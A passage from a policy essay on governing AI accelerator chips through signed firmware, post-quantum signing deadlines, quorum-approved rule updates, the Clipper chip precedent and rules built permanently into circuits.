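The NSA treats firmware as urgent in CNSA 2.0, its list of approved methods, and approves LMS and a related method, XMSS, specifically for signing firmware and software. Slides by an NSA speaker, Stern (2026), list ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general and give dates for whole systems. The dates for civilian agencies come from a June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026).

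| Date | Requirement | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Prefer CNSA 2.0 methods for signing firmware, where available | National security systems |
| 1 January 2027 | Use quantum-resistant methods in new purchases | National security systems |
| 2030 | Use only CNSA 2.0 methods for signing firmware; all equipment capable of quantum resistance | National security systems |
| 2031 | All systems quantum-resistant | National security systems |
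| 31 December 2031 | Use post-quantum signatures | Other federal systems of high value or high impact |

The White House also told procurement officials to propose a rule requiring certain contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

None of these dates applies to an accelerator in a private data centre. They may still influence its design, because a manufacturer that sells to both governments and companies would rather not make two boot ROMs. A chip that a company buys at the end of 2026 and uses for three years would retire just before the 2030 deadline for firmware. That timing would reduce the risk from a future quantum computer, but not from the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found, which already exist.

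The deadlines may be hard to meet. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) argues that the steps the NSA calls "immediate" will take months or years, and that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required federal certification in September. Rushing out a new boot ROM could be the worst outcome, because mistakes in the new code would also be permanent.

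### Rules that several parties can update

Rules about AI will probably go out of date faster than code or cryptography. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (flexHEG), which proposes the separate guarantee processor described earlier, makes flexibility the main point of its design. The researchers concede that the risks they want to address are speculative to various degrees. They expect people to learn, for example, that some ways of training a model are much less dangerous than others, and they want chips to be able to adopt better rules as a result.

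Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a guarantee system built into the accelerator itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from when the manufacturer began work. A new rule in fixed circuits could take about as long. By contrast, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working, so a new rule could reach all of them within three months. The interval could be made longer or shorter. Compulsory updates would also stop owners from continuing to use an old, flawed release by declining the new one.

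The approval requirements for updates would be adjustable. The chip would store them in advance and accept a new rule only if enough of the named parties had signed it. The required signers could range from the owner alone to a set minimum number of states. Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could need different approvals, such as two signatures to fix a bug and five to raise a limit on training.

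Some invented numbers show what a quorum gains and costs. Suppose seven parties each hold a key. Each key has a 10% chance of ending up with someone who wants to weaken the rule, and each party has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable when the chips need an urgent repair. If these events are independent, the chances are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that someone can weaken the rule | Chance that the repair fails to pass |
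|---|---|---|
| 1, from a single key holder | 10% | 10% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring four of seven key holders to agree makes the rule much harder to weaken than relying on a single key holder, and urgent repairs are much more likely to succeed. Requiring everyone to agree makes the rule extremely hard to weaken, but more than half of urgent repairs would fail. The table makes every quorum look better than it is because it assumes the key holders are independent. Allied governments may act together, and several parties may keep their keys in the same model of signing machine.

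### What the updaters could do

One objection to updatable rules is that anyone who can improve a rule can also weaken it. The parties to a quorum could agree to do so, and they might be most tempted when the rule matters most. If all seven governments came to believe that they were losing an AI race to an eighth, they could jointly sign a valid update that removed the limits on their own chips.

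A quorum could also change its own rules. Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that alter how the chip accepts later updates, which would be useful when a country joins or leaves an agreement. But five of seven parties could then approve an update that lets any two of them approve later ones. A designer could prevent this by putting the required number of approvals and the parties' key fingerprints in write-once memory, though no new member could then ever be added to chips already in use.

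Compulsory updates can also let a minority of parties shut the chips down. If five of seven parties have to approve each update, any three can block it. If the chips stop after three months without an update, those three could shut down every accelerator under the agreement by refusing to sign. One solution would be to require fewer signatures for renewing the existing rules than for changing them. If two signatures were enough for a renewal, six of the seven parties would have to refuse before the chips stopped.

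The updaters might also add powers that nobody had agreed to. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes through. That lets it verify claims about a training run without revealing the details, but an abusive update could make it copy a customer's data or stop the chips of one unpopular company. The proposal's main protection is that outsiders could inspect the design and its code. Petrie and Aarne also require that the design contain no back doors for surveillance or control. Inspection helps only if it also covers every later update and if someone has time to object before a chip installs it.

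Buyers already worry about this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20, another accelerator made for the Chinese market, had a back door for tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia said it had none. A chip with a declared off-switch would be harder to sell unless the buyer's own government held one of the keys. That is an argument for a quorum of states rather than a single American regulator.

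### The Clipper chip

Opponents of government control over hardware often cite the Clipper chip, as NVIDIA does in arguing against kill switches. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls with a method the NSA had designed, and the government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen.

The government split each key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury. An investigator needed both parts, a two-of-two quorum. This did little to reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch. The encryption method was classified, so most outside experts could not examine it.

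In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the Clipper chip's strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The scheme therefore risked exposing honest users without reliably catching the people it was aimed at. Few private customers bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

Clipper is a mixed precedent for safety firmware. A licence that stops an accelerator does not need access to anyone's encryption keys or data, so it lacks Clipper's most criticised feature. The guarantee processor is closer to Clipper because it would see the customer's data. FlexHEG's open design and international quorum address two of the main complaints about Clipper, secrecy and control by one government. Blaze's result is harder to dismiss because it came from a flaw in a chip that the NSA itself had designed to keep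 control over how people used it.

### A rule that its author cannot revoke

An unchangeable rule removes the need to trust whoever holds the update keys. It can also make a promise believable. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the ability to back down, because the other side then has no reason to wait for a change of mind.

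Suppose two rival states agree not to link more than 256 accelerators in a cluster. If each state's manufacturer enforces the limit in signed firmware, each government has to wonder whether the other will order its manufacturer to sign a version without it. This worry grows before elections and during crises. If both manufacturers build the limit into the circuits, a new government can't remove it with an update, so neither state has to guess what the other's future leaders will do.

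The commitment depends on the physical protection around the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that tamper-evidence is enough to verify what a chip has already done, because cheating would be visible. A commitment about future use requires an enclosure that can disable the chip, because otherwise a state could openly break the seals and keep using the chip.

A quorum that requires both rivals to sign any change would provide much of the assurance of a fixed rule. Neither could lift the limit alone, but they could raise it together if 256 turned out to be too low. This seems better than a fixed rule for most agreements between states. A fixed rule is better when a party distrusts the whole quorum, as a chip's owner or a small country without a key might.

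Such parties might benefit most from permanent limits on the updaters. A designer could build a minimum for the cluster-size limit into the circuits, say 64 chips, and let the quorum set the limit anywhere above it. The quorum could then tighten the rule in an emergency but could never use it to shut down a university laboratory with 50 accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* has a category for such guarantees, "irrevocably allowed workloads". The paper also proposes keeping the circuit that destroys a chip after tampering completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

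The same proposal describes how a leading developer could promise another state permanent access to its model. The model would run on protected chips in that state's own data centre, where the developer could not withdraw it and the state could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Because the state would keep this access even if its relations with the developer worsened, it might be less inclined to race or to attack. But if the model had a serious flaw, it would be as hard to withdraw as a flawed boot ROM.

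A permanent rule binds only the chips that contain it. A government that wanted to abandon its promise could order new accelerators without the limit, and by Epoch AI's estimate the old ones would no longer matter at the frontier within about four years of the new generation's launch. The other side would have some warning if it could see what the factories were making.
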